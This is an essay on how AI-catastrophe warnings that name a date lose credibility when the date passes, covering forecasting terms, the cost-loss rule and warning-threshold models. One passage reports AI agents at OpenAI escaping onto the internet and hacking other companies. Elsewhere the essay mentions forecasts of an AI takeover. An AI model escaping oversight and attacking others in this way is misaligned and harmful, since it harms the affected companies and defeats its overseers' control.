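# Credibility costs when predicted AI emergencies fail to arrive on schedule

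## How a missed date can weaken a later warning

People who think that dangerous AI may arrive soon often say when they expect it. Some name a year, and others give a range or a probability that listeners shorten to a single year. If that year passes without the predicted emergency, the audience may trust the next warning less, even if it rests on much better evidence. Researchers who study warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

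On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from the rival AI company Anthropic. Coxon wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed in public and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two days later, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views and was the subject of Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). That headline kept Coxon's "could", but it presented a report of what AI developers believe as Coxon's own claim and changed the looser "end of the decade" to 2030. If 2030 passes without such a catastrophe, many readers will remember the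 warning as a missed deadline.

### The fable and its two meanings

In the Library of Congress' text of the fable, *The Shepherd Boy & the Wolf*, a bored boy minding his master's sheep shouts "Wolf!" to amuse himself. The villagers run to the pasture and find him laughing. A few days later he does it again. When a real wolf comes and the boy shouts, the villagers stay where they are, and the wolf kills a great many of the sheep. The moral is "Liars are not believed even when they speak the truth."

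People now say that someone "cried wolf" even when the alarm was honest but nothing came of it. This looser sense has old roots. Samuel Croxall, an eighteenth-century English editor of Aesop, applied the fable to politics, where alarms over "imaginary dangers" go on until the cry grows "stale and threadbare". In the headline of Thomas Friedman's column *It's time to cry wolf over AI* (2026), the phrase means little more than sounding the alarm, and doing so is a good thing.

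A listener learns different things from false alarms in the two senses. A villager who catches the boy laughing learns that the boy's shouts carry no information about wolves. A villager who runs out for an honest watchman and finds a large dog learns only that this watchman sometimes mistakes dogs for wolves, so his next shout is still some evidence of a wolf.

So it matters whether an audience sees a failed warning as a lie or a mistake, and in Coxon's case people disagreed from the start. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull The Plug, called the warnings "criti-hype", meaning self-criticism that advertises how powerful the product is. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon quit two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. This is decent evidence that he means what he wrote,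 but not that he is right about 2030, since a sincere person can be badly wrong about a date.

The fable also leaves out the long wait before a forecast can be checked. Villagers can test a shout within minutes by running to the pasture. People who hear a warning about the end of the decade cannot check it directly for years, and the forecaster may revise the estimate several times in the meantime.

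### What the terms mean

In this field, a *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In April 2026, for example, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. It defines that milestone as the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A timeline of this kind does not predict whether anyone will be harmed.

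*AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do. Definitions vary, so two people can both predict "AGI by 2030", but only one may turn out to be right. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo and his co-authors belong to, requires AI to match top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks. Someone who requires it to match only an ordinary office worker could announce AGI years earlier on the same evidence.

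A *dated warning* is one that names the year by which a danger will arrive, or that many people hear that way. Coxon's post counts as one because of how people heard it, whatever he intended. Hubinger's reply may count too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside increasingly hear a safety alarm.

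A *missed date* is a predicted date that passes without the predicted event. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they still could not. Simon's forecast is an early entry in the *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026), an anonymous online list. A *false alarm* is a warning not followed by the event it warned of, whether or not the warning was reasonable at the time. A mayor who evacuates a riverside district for a flood that stops short of the levee top has given a false alarm, but may still have made the right decision.

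The terms *mode* and *median* also cause trouble. The mode of a forecast is the most likely year, and the median is the first year by which the event is at least 50% likely to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is 2027, and the median is 2030 because the running total first passes 50% that year (20, 35, 47, 55). Although 2027 is the forecaster's "most likely year", the forecast gives an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year.

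Real forecasts can also have a median that differs from the mode. While Kokotajlo's group was writing its scenario *AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028 but his mode did not change, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported at the launch. Newspapers later compared the group's old mode with its new median, which made the revision look bigger than it was. The group corrected this mistake in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

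*Calibration* is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 10% chance and about ten of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the archive files the sentence among its falsified predictions. But "more probable than not" allows for a chance of almost one in two that nobody would, so we can learn little about Good's calibration from this one miss.

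### Four claims inside one warning

The warning "AI could destroy us by 2030, so we must act now" contains at least four claims: that AI will reach a certain level of ability by 2030, that it will reach that level eventually, that AI at that level would be dangerous, and that people should start preparing today.

In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro (2026) draws even finer distinctions. He or she argues that even if dangerous capabilities exist by 2030, it doesn't follow that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat the safeguards, and that they will then eliminate humanity, all by that date. Each step needs its own argument. We also can't simply guess a probability for each step and multiply them, because the uncertainties may be linked. For example, a world that deploys dangerous AI in a hurry probably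 also has poor safeguards.

If AI has not reached the stated level by 2030, that will refute the claim about the year, at least for anyone who stated it without qualification. It will be much weaker evidence against the claim that AI will get there eventually. Machines could not do all of a man's work in 1985, but that alone did not show they never would. A long run of missed dates would be stronger evidence, and so would finding the particular obstacle that had held the work up.

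Whether a missed date weakens the claim that AI is dangerous depends on why the disaster didn't happen. If AI never reached the predicted level, nobody has tested whether AI at that level is dangerous. If AI did reach it, and companies and governments used it widely for several years without disaster, then the timeline was right and the case for danger is much weaker. Critics and defenders of a failed warning can easily misunderstand each other, because "it didn't happen" could describe either situation.

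Some warnings about danger give no date. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. Axios quoted this beside Hubinger's ten-year estimate in the same week's coverage. A decade without superintelligence would neither weaken nor support Christiano's statement, so it is durable but also hard to test.

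Whether to prepare now depends on how long preparation takes. If a working system of international inspections takes ten years to build, the case for starting today remains largely intact when the expected date moves from five years away to fifteen. But the same delay would undo the case for an emergency halt if the only argument for it was that two years remained. Davila Montenegro adds that a credible mechanism for severe harm can justify precautions, such as independent evaluation, before anyone has a precise probability, let alone a year.

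### Who bears the cost

Someone who predicts an AI emergency by a certain date bears only part of the harm that a missed date may cause. Similarly, in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the boy raises false alarms for fun and his master loses most of the flock.

The forecaster loses standing, often fairly, but so may the people around the forecaster, including those who never endorsed the date. This *spillover* can extend across unrelated subjects. Jones, arguing against Coxon's warning, cited Bill Gates's promise in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years, Mark Zuckerberg's prediction that people would soon live and work in the Metaverse, and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars within ten years. Coxon made none of these predictions, and none is about AI killing anyone. The connection is that the speakers all work in technology. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid,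 annoying distraction from its real problems*, likewise judges AI insiders as a class, arguing that most of their predictions have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* is a post on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts much effort into AI risk. In the discussion under the post, one sympathetic commenter predicted that the movement would "incur some credibility costs" for overestimating how close AGI is. The same commenter thought that even a one-in-ten chance of AGI from current methods was more than enough to justify the work, but being right about that would not prevent the loss of credibility.

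A missed date can also make the topic itself embarrassing, even if it doesn't embarrass any particular expert. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence and, in September 2026, was calling fellow senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. If a politician stakes their reputation on a warning and the predicted emergency doesn't arrive on time, they have a reason to avoid the topic next time, regardless of who raises it or what evidence they have.

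The public has the most to lose if the danger is real and arrives after people have stopped listening. Even Jones, who thinks the extinction warnings are empty, includes ordinary citizens among those harmed, because they "no longer know what to believe" and may suspect that talk of extinction is a cover for everyday harms such as copyright theft.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People usually give warnings hoping to prevent what they predict. If others act and succeed, the disaster doesn't happen, and to an onlooker the result looks the same as a groundless alarm. A prediction that stops itself from coming true is called a *self-defeating prophecy*. The resulting mistake is called the *preparedness paradox*. Good preparation keeps the damage small, which makes the preparation look unnecessary. People still argue this way about the Y2K computer bug. After governments restricted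 the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, that problem eased too, and in 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh cited the silence about ozone as a sign that it had never been worth the worry.

With AI this could happen in two ways. A deliberate slowdown would delay the date at which AI reaches a given ability, while better safety work could remove the harm without changing that date. Careful forecasters state such conditions in advance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments imposed one in early 2027 and the year ended without the milestone, the forecast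 would not have failed.

After any missed date, a forecaster can say the prediction assumed that nobody would slow down or fix the problem. That explanation deserves more belief if the forecaster stated the condition beforehand and outsiders can see that somebody did slow down, or fix the problem, enough that it could have changed the outcome. If nobody slows down and 2027 still ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the condition doesn't excuse the miss.

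People have drawn three policies from these arguments. Some who take the danger seriously would leave years out of public warnings, because they fear losing their audience before the danger is real. Others would name the date they believe, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) did in *AI 2027*, having found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. Sceptics such as the political scientist John Mueller see failed predictions as a reason to dismiss the next alarm. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) compares the AI warnings with a century of failed prophecies of war and ruin.

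## The case against putting dates on AI warnings

Some people would leave years out of public warnings because they think a date adds nothing. In their view, everyone would have the same reasons to prepare even if dangerous AI were thirty years away. Several of them also fear a backlash. That fear is a prediction about how audiences behave, so events can test it, but the claim that timing is irrelevant has to be judged on its reasoning.

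### A quiet 2028

In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and several company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and political leaders promised to look into it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at the University of Cambridge, worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. He thought AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty, but his lay colleagues were hearing something much more urgent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was saying five to twenty years, not always with caveats.

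Ó hÉigeartaigh then imagined the next five years. Experts and politicians stake their reputations on the warning. AI brings many of the promised benefits, along with the everyday harms that critics of existing systems had already stressed, and humanity does not go extinct. By 2028 the alarm of 2023 is "starting to look a bit silly", and people compare it to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on the exhaustion of the world's resources that many remember as a failed prophecy. But on his longer timeline, the risk starts to become acute in the late 2020s. Campaigners now need governments to act together, and they have to persuade leaders who remember how foolish supporters of the earlier warning looked.

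Warnings can lose credibility even if nobody predicts extinction by 2028. Hinton's range ran to 2043. Audiences infer a deadline from how urgent the warning sounds and how patient they are, so removing the years from speeches would not be enough. Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted campaigners to say outright that nobody knew when AI this dangerous would arrive and that it would quite likely take more than a decade, and then explain why the work couldn't wait. He also wanted them to stay on good terms with people concerned with AI's everyday harms, who would probably look right in five years and who supported many of the same rules, such as outside evaluation and licensing. He did not think the campaign had been a mistake.

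By the end of 2025, the worry centered on 2027. For *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an MIT Technology Review article, Lovely (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, feared that some colleagues' aggressive timelines were setting them up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. She did not think a missed prediction should disqualify anyone from being heard later, but she expected it to hurt them anyway, along with people who had never given a short timeline. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, predicted that if life still looked normal in 2027, people would feel that the whole worldview had been falsified. He was annoyed that listeners assumed he believed in short timelines, which his argument did not require.

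Some officials dismissed the warnings before 2027 arrived. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 after much hype, and many users found it a letdown. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". When a co-creator of *AI 2027* later postponed its scenario, Krishnan was angry about that too, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

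One disappointing product could not prove anything about 2027, let alone about whether AGI would be dangerous. Sacks's use of the plural also included people with very different timelines, much as Toner feared. Still, this is only modest evidence of a cry-wolf effect. Lovely counts both men among the industry figures in Washington who saw a chance to loosen the approach to AI safety, so they may have used the disappointment to argue for something they already wanted. Stronger evidence would be a legislator who took the warnings seriously in 2023 and stopped because a predicted date passed without the emergency.

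Marcus, a sceptic who thinks today's systems are nowhere near AGI, shares this fear. In another essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warned that people may not listen when AGI does arrive.

### If the bubble bursts

A stock-market crash could do the same damage even if no forecast had reached its date. The December 2025 post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued that the same optimism drives both AI investment and the belief that AGI is near, so a crash would be "a strong signal" that the optimism was misplaced. Others in the effective altruism movement worry that outsiders now see AI safety and belief in imminent AGI as a single package. If so, a crash would also discredit safety work, including that of people who expect AGI in 2050.

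Whether a crash *should* count against the forecasts depends on what investors were paying for. One commenter on the post, who had read every analyst report they could find, said that none treated AGI as a serious consideration and that analysts valued AI as a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet that would help with spreadsheets, online shopping and customer support. If that is right, share prices never reflected a forecast of AGI, so a fall in prices can't directly refute one.

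The same contributor thought a crash could still be informative, by analogy with chess. A computer that can't play chess competently is surely not close to general intelligence, but one that can play may not be close either. Similarly, a crash caused by AI failing at ordinary office work would be evidence against AGI arriving soon, while one caused by rising interest rates or too many data centres would be very little evidence either way. I expect few newspaper readers would distinguish between these causes just after a crash had reduced their pensions.

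### Would visible progress keep the concern alive?

Several commenters thought Ó hÉigeartaigh's scenario was too gloomy. One argued that if dangerous AI were twenty or thirty years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and people would sense that more was coming, so they would be unlikely to accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and rated it plausible to likely. Another commenter added that even if research stalled, AI companions and personal assistants would be strange enough to keep people asking where AI was heading.

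A third commenter disagreed, arguing that if AI systems are impressive and useful and do no large-scale harm, people will conclude that they are safe and say that the "doomers" slowed down something wonderful.

The disagreement is about what the public learns from progress. Better AI shows that the technology is advancing, not that it will do harm, and years of harmless use would suggest that it won't. Incidents can be evidence of harm, and 2026 had some. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a September retrospective on a book about AI and extinction, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recounted how AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and, by July, were hacking other companies. That same month Coxon's warning drew a huge audience, so the dismissals of August 2025 had plainly not ended interest in the subject.

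The hopeful commenters have done better so far. But Ó hÉigeartaigh feared a long quiet stretch, and 2026 was not quiet. Nobody yet knows how the public would treat the warnings after five uneventful years.

### Asteroids, treaties and atom bombs

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of a well-known book on controlling AI, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". If a large asteroid were going to hit the Earth in 2067, he said, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2066, because they wouldn't know how long it takes to deflect an asteroid. Similarly, nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control AI that is smarter than people.

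The asteroid in Russell's example, however, has a date. Astronomers could calculate its orbit and tell governments how many years they had. If it were due in 40,000 years, waiting a while would be sensible. The example shows that a distant date is a bad excuse for delay when the preparation may be long, but people still need some reason to think the danger could arrive within the time it takes to get ready.

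Krueger expected that international coordination on AI could take decades, which would make it urgent even if dangerous AI were decades off. If a treaty takes twenty years and dangerous AI is forty years away, governments can safely wait for twenty. If dangerous AI is only ten years away, they are too late for the treaty and need something faster. A government that can't tell which is true has a good reason to start now, since early talks take few resources and a late treaty may be useless.

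Before ChatGPT, people could argue sensibly about whether to prepare for very advanced AI without predicting the year it would arrive. In a 2025 newsletter post, Toner recalled that "short timelines" used to mean ten or twenty years. People who held them wanted to begin safety research, build international agreement on which systems were too dangerous, and protect AI companies from theft, because all of this might take years or decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that very advanced AI would arrive within about thirty years. An 8,500-word essay from 2016 defended a more than 10% chance that it would arrive by 2036.

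Toner told Lovely that AGI at any time in the next thirty years would justify having a lot of people work on it, and that most predictions now put it between a few years and twenty years away. I find this the most convincing argument for warnings without dates. It sets an outer limit instead of a specific date, so if 2027 or 2028 passed without AGI, that would barely weaken it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further and decline to forecast a date at all. Yudkowsky has also complained about the year in the title of *AI 2027*. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, argues that it can be easy to predict that a technology is possible and will matter a great deal, but hard even for the person who understands it best to predict the year it will arrive. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United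 States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to the forecasting website Metaculus, where between 2021 and 2023 the community's estimate for the arrival of general AI moved from 2049 to 2033. They doubt that the date will ever become clear while there is still time to act on it.

Szilard's letter, which Albert Einstein signed, did address timing, though. It gave no year, but it said that uranium might become an important source of energy "in the immediate future", so President Roosevelt could tell that the matter was urgent. It also asked for measures that would have been useful on almost any schedule, such as regular contact between the government and physicists, and a secure supply of uranium ore.

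Yudkowsky used to be less reticent about timing. In March 2023, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for advice to young people, he told them not to expect a long life. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) recalled an older claim of his, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The reviewer conceded that a serial doom-monger can still be right. The failed prediction supports Yudkowsky's present policy of not giving dates, since it is an example of a hard call going wrong. But the review shows that critics can hold a date against someone fifteen years after it passed, even when he has stopped giving new ones.

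### What a warning loses without a date

An undated warning lasts because the passage of time can't refute it. This also protects cranks, and outsiders find it hard to tell an honest refusal to forecast from a wish to avoid being held to a prediction. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* criticizes Elon Musk for predicting, every year for roughly seven years, that Teslas would have full self-driving within about a year. We know his record is bad because he gave dates.

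Part of an undated warning can still be tested. Krueger told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing safety tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026). Anyone could refute this by producing a test that does show safety. Claims about present systems and methods can be checked this way whatever happens to the timeline, but the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can't be tested without building the system it warns about.

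The other problem with undated warnings is that officials lack the money to deal with every danger and must rank them partly by when they are expected. A minister can agree with every word of an undated warning about AI and still put it below next winter's flu. Climate campaigners use target years partly to prevent this. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks people's AGI timelines should cover a wide range of dates, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists "treating 'we don't know' as permission to carry on as usual" among the mistakes he sees. A range or a probability would at least help the minister rank AI against other dangers.

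Journalists also want to know when. Handelsblatt introduced its January 2026 interview with Russell, *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), by promising German readers an explanation of when AI would become an existential threat. Russell asked for a condition: developers should have to prove that AGI or superintelligence is safe and benefits people. He admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI, much harder than for an aeroplane.

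### Which policies depend on the date

Some preparations would be useful on almost any timeline. RAND, an American research organisation, has advised the United States to keep its options open because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, the plan includes AI safety research, technology for verifying future agreements, expertise in regulation, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A government that funded these in 2026 would not look foolish if nothing dramatic had happened by 2030.

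Timing still affects which research to fund. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the researcher Tsvi complains that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much into plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, and too little into plans that help if it takes longer. If AGI is thirty years away, people will wish they had started the neglected plans.

The case for an immediate pause depends much more on timing. From the first day, people lose whatever the paused systems would have done for medicine or the economy. If dangerous AI were certainly thirty years away, most of that loss would bring no benefit. Campaigners for a pause therefore tend to cite a near date, or at least a real chance of one. In *AI risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argued in January that the deadline for a global treaty should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the usual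 50%, and that the 10% year was 2026.

Given the stakes, a 10% chance of AGI by a given year is a reasonable threshold for deciding when to act. But a public warning that names the year is likely to look wrong later. If such 10% estimates are well calibrated, about nine in ten of these deadlines will pass without AGI, and people who remember only the year will consider each missed deadline a false alarm.

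In *Stop AI Now*, Krueger tries to argue for a pause without giving a date. The essay compares AI development to a runaway train heading into fog, with a cliff somewhere ahead. Stopping would take time, because the US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and a few others, and then bring in the rest of the world. The United States could pause alone sooner, but only until its rivals caught up. Stopping is also getting harder, because AI companies grow richer each year and AI becomes more embedded in everything.

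Krueger also uses the uncertainty about dates to argue against people who would rather pause later, when researchers will have more advanced models to study. Their plan works only if they know where the cliff is and brake just before it. I think he is right, so a last-minute pause needs better forecasting than an immediate one. But a cliff that "could be anywhere" could also be very far away, and a driver who was sure it was a thousand miles off would not brake today. Krueger's argument for pausing now doesn't depend on a particular year, but it does depend on a fair chance that the cliff is close.

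Zvi Mowshowitz, whose AI newsletter is widely read, wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026) that a plan is no good if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case superintelligence doesn't appear that year.

### How the argument fared in 2026

Most of the people Lovely interviewed said their timelines had grown slightly longer over the previous year, which made it easy to say that dates didn't matter. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that many experts then suddenly began predicting, in early 2026, an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

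Krueger started giving a number of years in his warnings. In his January essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass people across the board in "roughly five years" unless something changed. On February 2 he told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was "about five years away" if nobody acted. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the same hearing that AI might be able to do any human cognitive task within one to five years.

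Krueger had not contradicted himself. He attached a condition, and he told the MPs not to wait for more evidence that the risk was imminent. But in 2031 they may well remember the five years more than anything else in his testimony.

The number is also hard to reconcile with his view that coordination could take decades, because a treaty that took twenty years would come fifteen years too late. This may be part of why he talks so much about hardware. He told the committee that governments could stop the race by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, since so few companies are involved. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* also reports that he suggested ending production of advanced AI chips as the most robust way to stop it.

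Russell still got attention without naming a year. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), a February article about his warning, mentioned human extinction in its headline but gave no date. Yudkowsky and his co-authors called their September retrospective "One Year Closer", which suggests a countdown without giving an end date.

The sharpest change came from Paul Christiano, whose warning in September had no date. By November, as Mowshowitz reported, he was predicting very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, and calling for a pause. The next day, the defence news site Defense One ran *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) under a headline saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Others thought people were overreacting. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected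 that the new evidence concerned AI speeding up AI research, and did not show that the resulting systems would soon match top experts at everything else.

If 2027 ends without an AI emergency, Christiano's new warning will hurt his credibility more than the old one could have. But someone who thinks AI could take over within a year can hardly ask governments for a pause without saying so.

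## The case for warning early and naming the date you believe

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people are much too ashamed of false alarms. Several people have asked her whether the AI safety community "cried wolf" about some earlier GPT model. Her first impulse was to say that she couldn't recall anyone doing so, but she came to think this was the wrong answer because it accepted the premise that even one false alarm would be a disgrace.

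### Why most good warnings are false alarms

People usually warn about grave events while those events are still unlikely, so most of the events they warn about don't happen. A lookout who waits until he is certain he has seen a wolf will spare the villagers many false alarms, but they will also lose sheep because he waited.

Weather forecasters use the *cost-loss rule*, which can also tell us how sure the lookout should be before raising the alarm. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The villagers lose *C* if they take the precaution and an average of *p* × *L* if they don't, so they should take it whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

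If a wolf attack is 100 times as bad as a run to the pasture, the threshold for shouting is a 1% chance of a wolf. Suppose the lookout shouts only when he thinks the chance is 5%, and that his estimates are accurate. The villagers will get 19 false alarms for each wolf on average, but the attack they prevent is still five times as bad as all twenty runs combined. However, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that the first five shouts will all be false, and by then most villages would have stopped listening. Grace's own example takes the reasoning to its limit, where the carnage is a hundred times worse than the precaution and up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one attack.

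Some institutions already work this way. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false positives so that they rarely send home a patient who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Price, also a philosopher, applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He criticizes the journal *Nature* for dismissing talk of extinction as "fearmongering narratives" in 2023, and argues that the editors could not have been nearly certain enough to set the concern aside safely.

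An obvious objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price concedes that the objection is reasonable and that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He thinks it has little force for AI, because experts give probabilities that are far from tiny. His reply is fair but incomplete, because other experts think the probability is negligible, and the cost-loss rule can't be used to choose between their estimates.

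The probability may also be wrong. *When should the fire alarm go off* models a sprinkler system that turns on when some measurement, such as smoke in the air, passes a threshold. In the settings tested, underestimating the odds of a fire by a factor of 20 could do much more damage than overestimating them by the same factor, especially when the disaster was rare and very destructive. When fire and dust gave heavily overlapping readings, a low threshold worked better. This seems close to the situation with AI, where people can't agree which signs matter.

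The arithmetic above also assumes that each warning is a separate chance of a wolf. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a village ignores a boy's third 5% warning and gets eaten. One reader asked which of two boys she meant. The first says every day that there is a 5% chance of a wolf that evening, and villagers who panic have misunderstood him. The second raises the alarm whenever he thinks it at least 5% likely that a wolf is in the village now. The reader thought people would come to ignore the second boy, as they ignore oversensitive car alarms.

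Forecasters who warned about AI in 2023, 2025 and 2026 were mostly describing one continuing development, so their errors can be linked, and neither boy is a good model for them. If someone has misunderstood how AI progress works, all of that person's warnings may fail together. Listeners can therefore learn more from a run of misses than they would from five unrelated false alarms. The cost-loss rule doesn't address how much they should adjust their trust in response.

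### When the neighbours do their own sums

The best objection in the comments on Grace's post is that the shepherd and his neighbours have different amounts to lose. A wolf may do the shepherd 100 times as much harm as an alarm does, but only 10 times as much for his neighbours, since the sheep aren't theirs. Answering an alarm is therefore worthwhile for them only if the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the shepherd shouts when the chance is 5%, the trouble of answering is twice the average loss it prevents. The neighbours are right to stay at home, even if they trust the shepherd completely and understand probability. Once they have learned this, they will also stay at home when there is a wolf.

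So it can be worthwhile for the shepherd to give a warning that isn't worthwhile for his neighbours to answer. He could shout only when the chance of a wolf is above 10%, or tell the neighbours how likely a wolf is and let them decide whether to come. He could also pay them 0.6 for each run. Their net cost would then fall to 0.4, less than the 0.5 they save, and he would still be much better off.

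Extinction caused by AI would kill both the people who gave the warning and the people who heard it, but they have unequal amounts to lose from precautions. If governments halted AI development, a campaigner would give up little, while a company that builds AI would lose its business and a patient might wait longer for a drug. The objection is therefore strongest against demands for a halt, and weak against a warning that asks only for research or inspections.

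Unlike the neighbours in this example, who are consistent, real listeners may tire of false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, asked how a forecaster should respond to that, starting with the costs in the fable. If six villagers each spend an hour worth $10 answering a false alarm, it costs $60, while losing three sheep at $200 each costs $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to 90% of his shouts could then be false. Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, and Roulston and Smith suggest that perhaps the boy's real mistake was to overestimate how rational they were.

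Their model adds a response rate, the chance that people act on a warning. In the simplest version, forecasts are accurate and every probability from 0 to 100% comes up equally often. The response rate equals the warning threshold, so if a forecaster warns whenever the probability is at least 30%, people act on 30% of the warnings. If responding costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the results are as follows.

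| Warn when the chance exceeds | Share of warnings that are false | Share of warnings people act on | Share of losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 21% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 5% | 90% | 17% |

A forecaster who warns at a 1% probability catches nearly every disaster but is ignored by almost everyone, while one who waits for 90% is heeded but misses most disasters. The best threshold is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 58%. Britain's Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather. That is far too high under the plain cost-loss rule, but Roulston and Smith suggest that the public's impatience with false alarms could justify it.

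This argument for keeping quiet about unlikely dangers depends on its assumptions. Roulston and Smith also tried more realistic cases, varying how tolerant listeners were and how often forecasts were confident. When listeners were only mildly intolerant and confident forecasts were common, the best threshold was about 30%, and moving to it from 1% cut total costs by more than half. When listeners were very intolerant and confident forecasts were rare, adjusting the threshold saved less than 5%, because such listeners act only when the forecaster is nearly certain, which is seldom.

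Warnings of AI catastrophe are probably closer to the second case. Few forecasters are close to certain of disaster by a given year, so if they waited until they were, they would hardly ever warn anyone. The Met Office can also set one warning threshold for a whole country, whereas AI has hundreds of independent forecasters, so one forecaster's silence barely reduces the number of failed predictions the public hears.

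Roulston and Smith assumed a curve for how people respond rather than measuring it, and they described the real relationship as poorly understood. They advised forecasters to publish probabilities and leave the decision to others, unless the forecasters are willing to state and defend their assumptions about their listeners.

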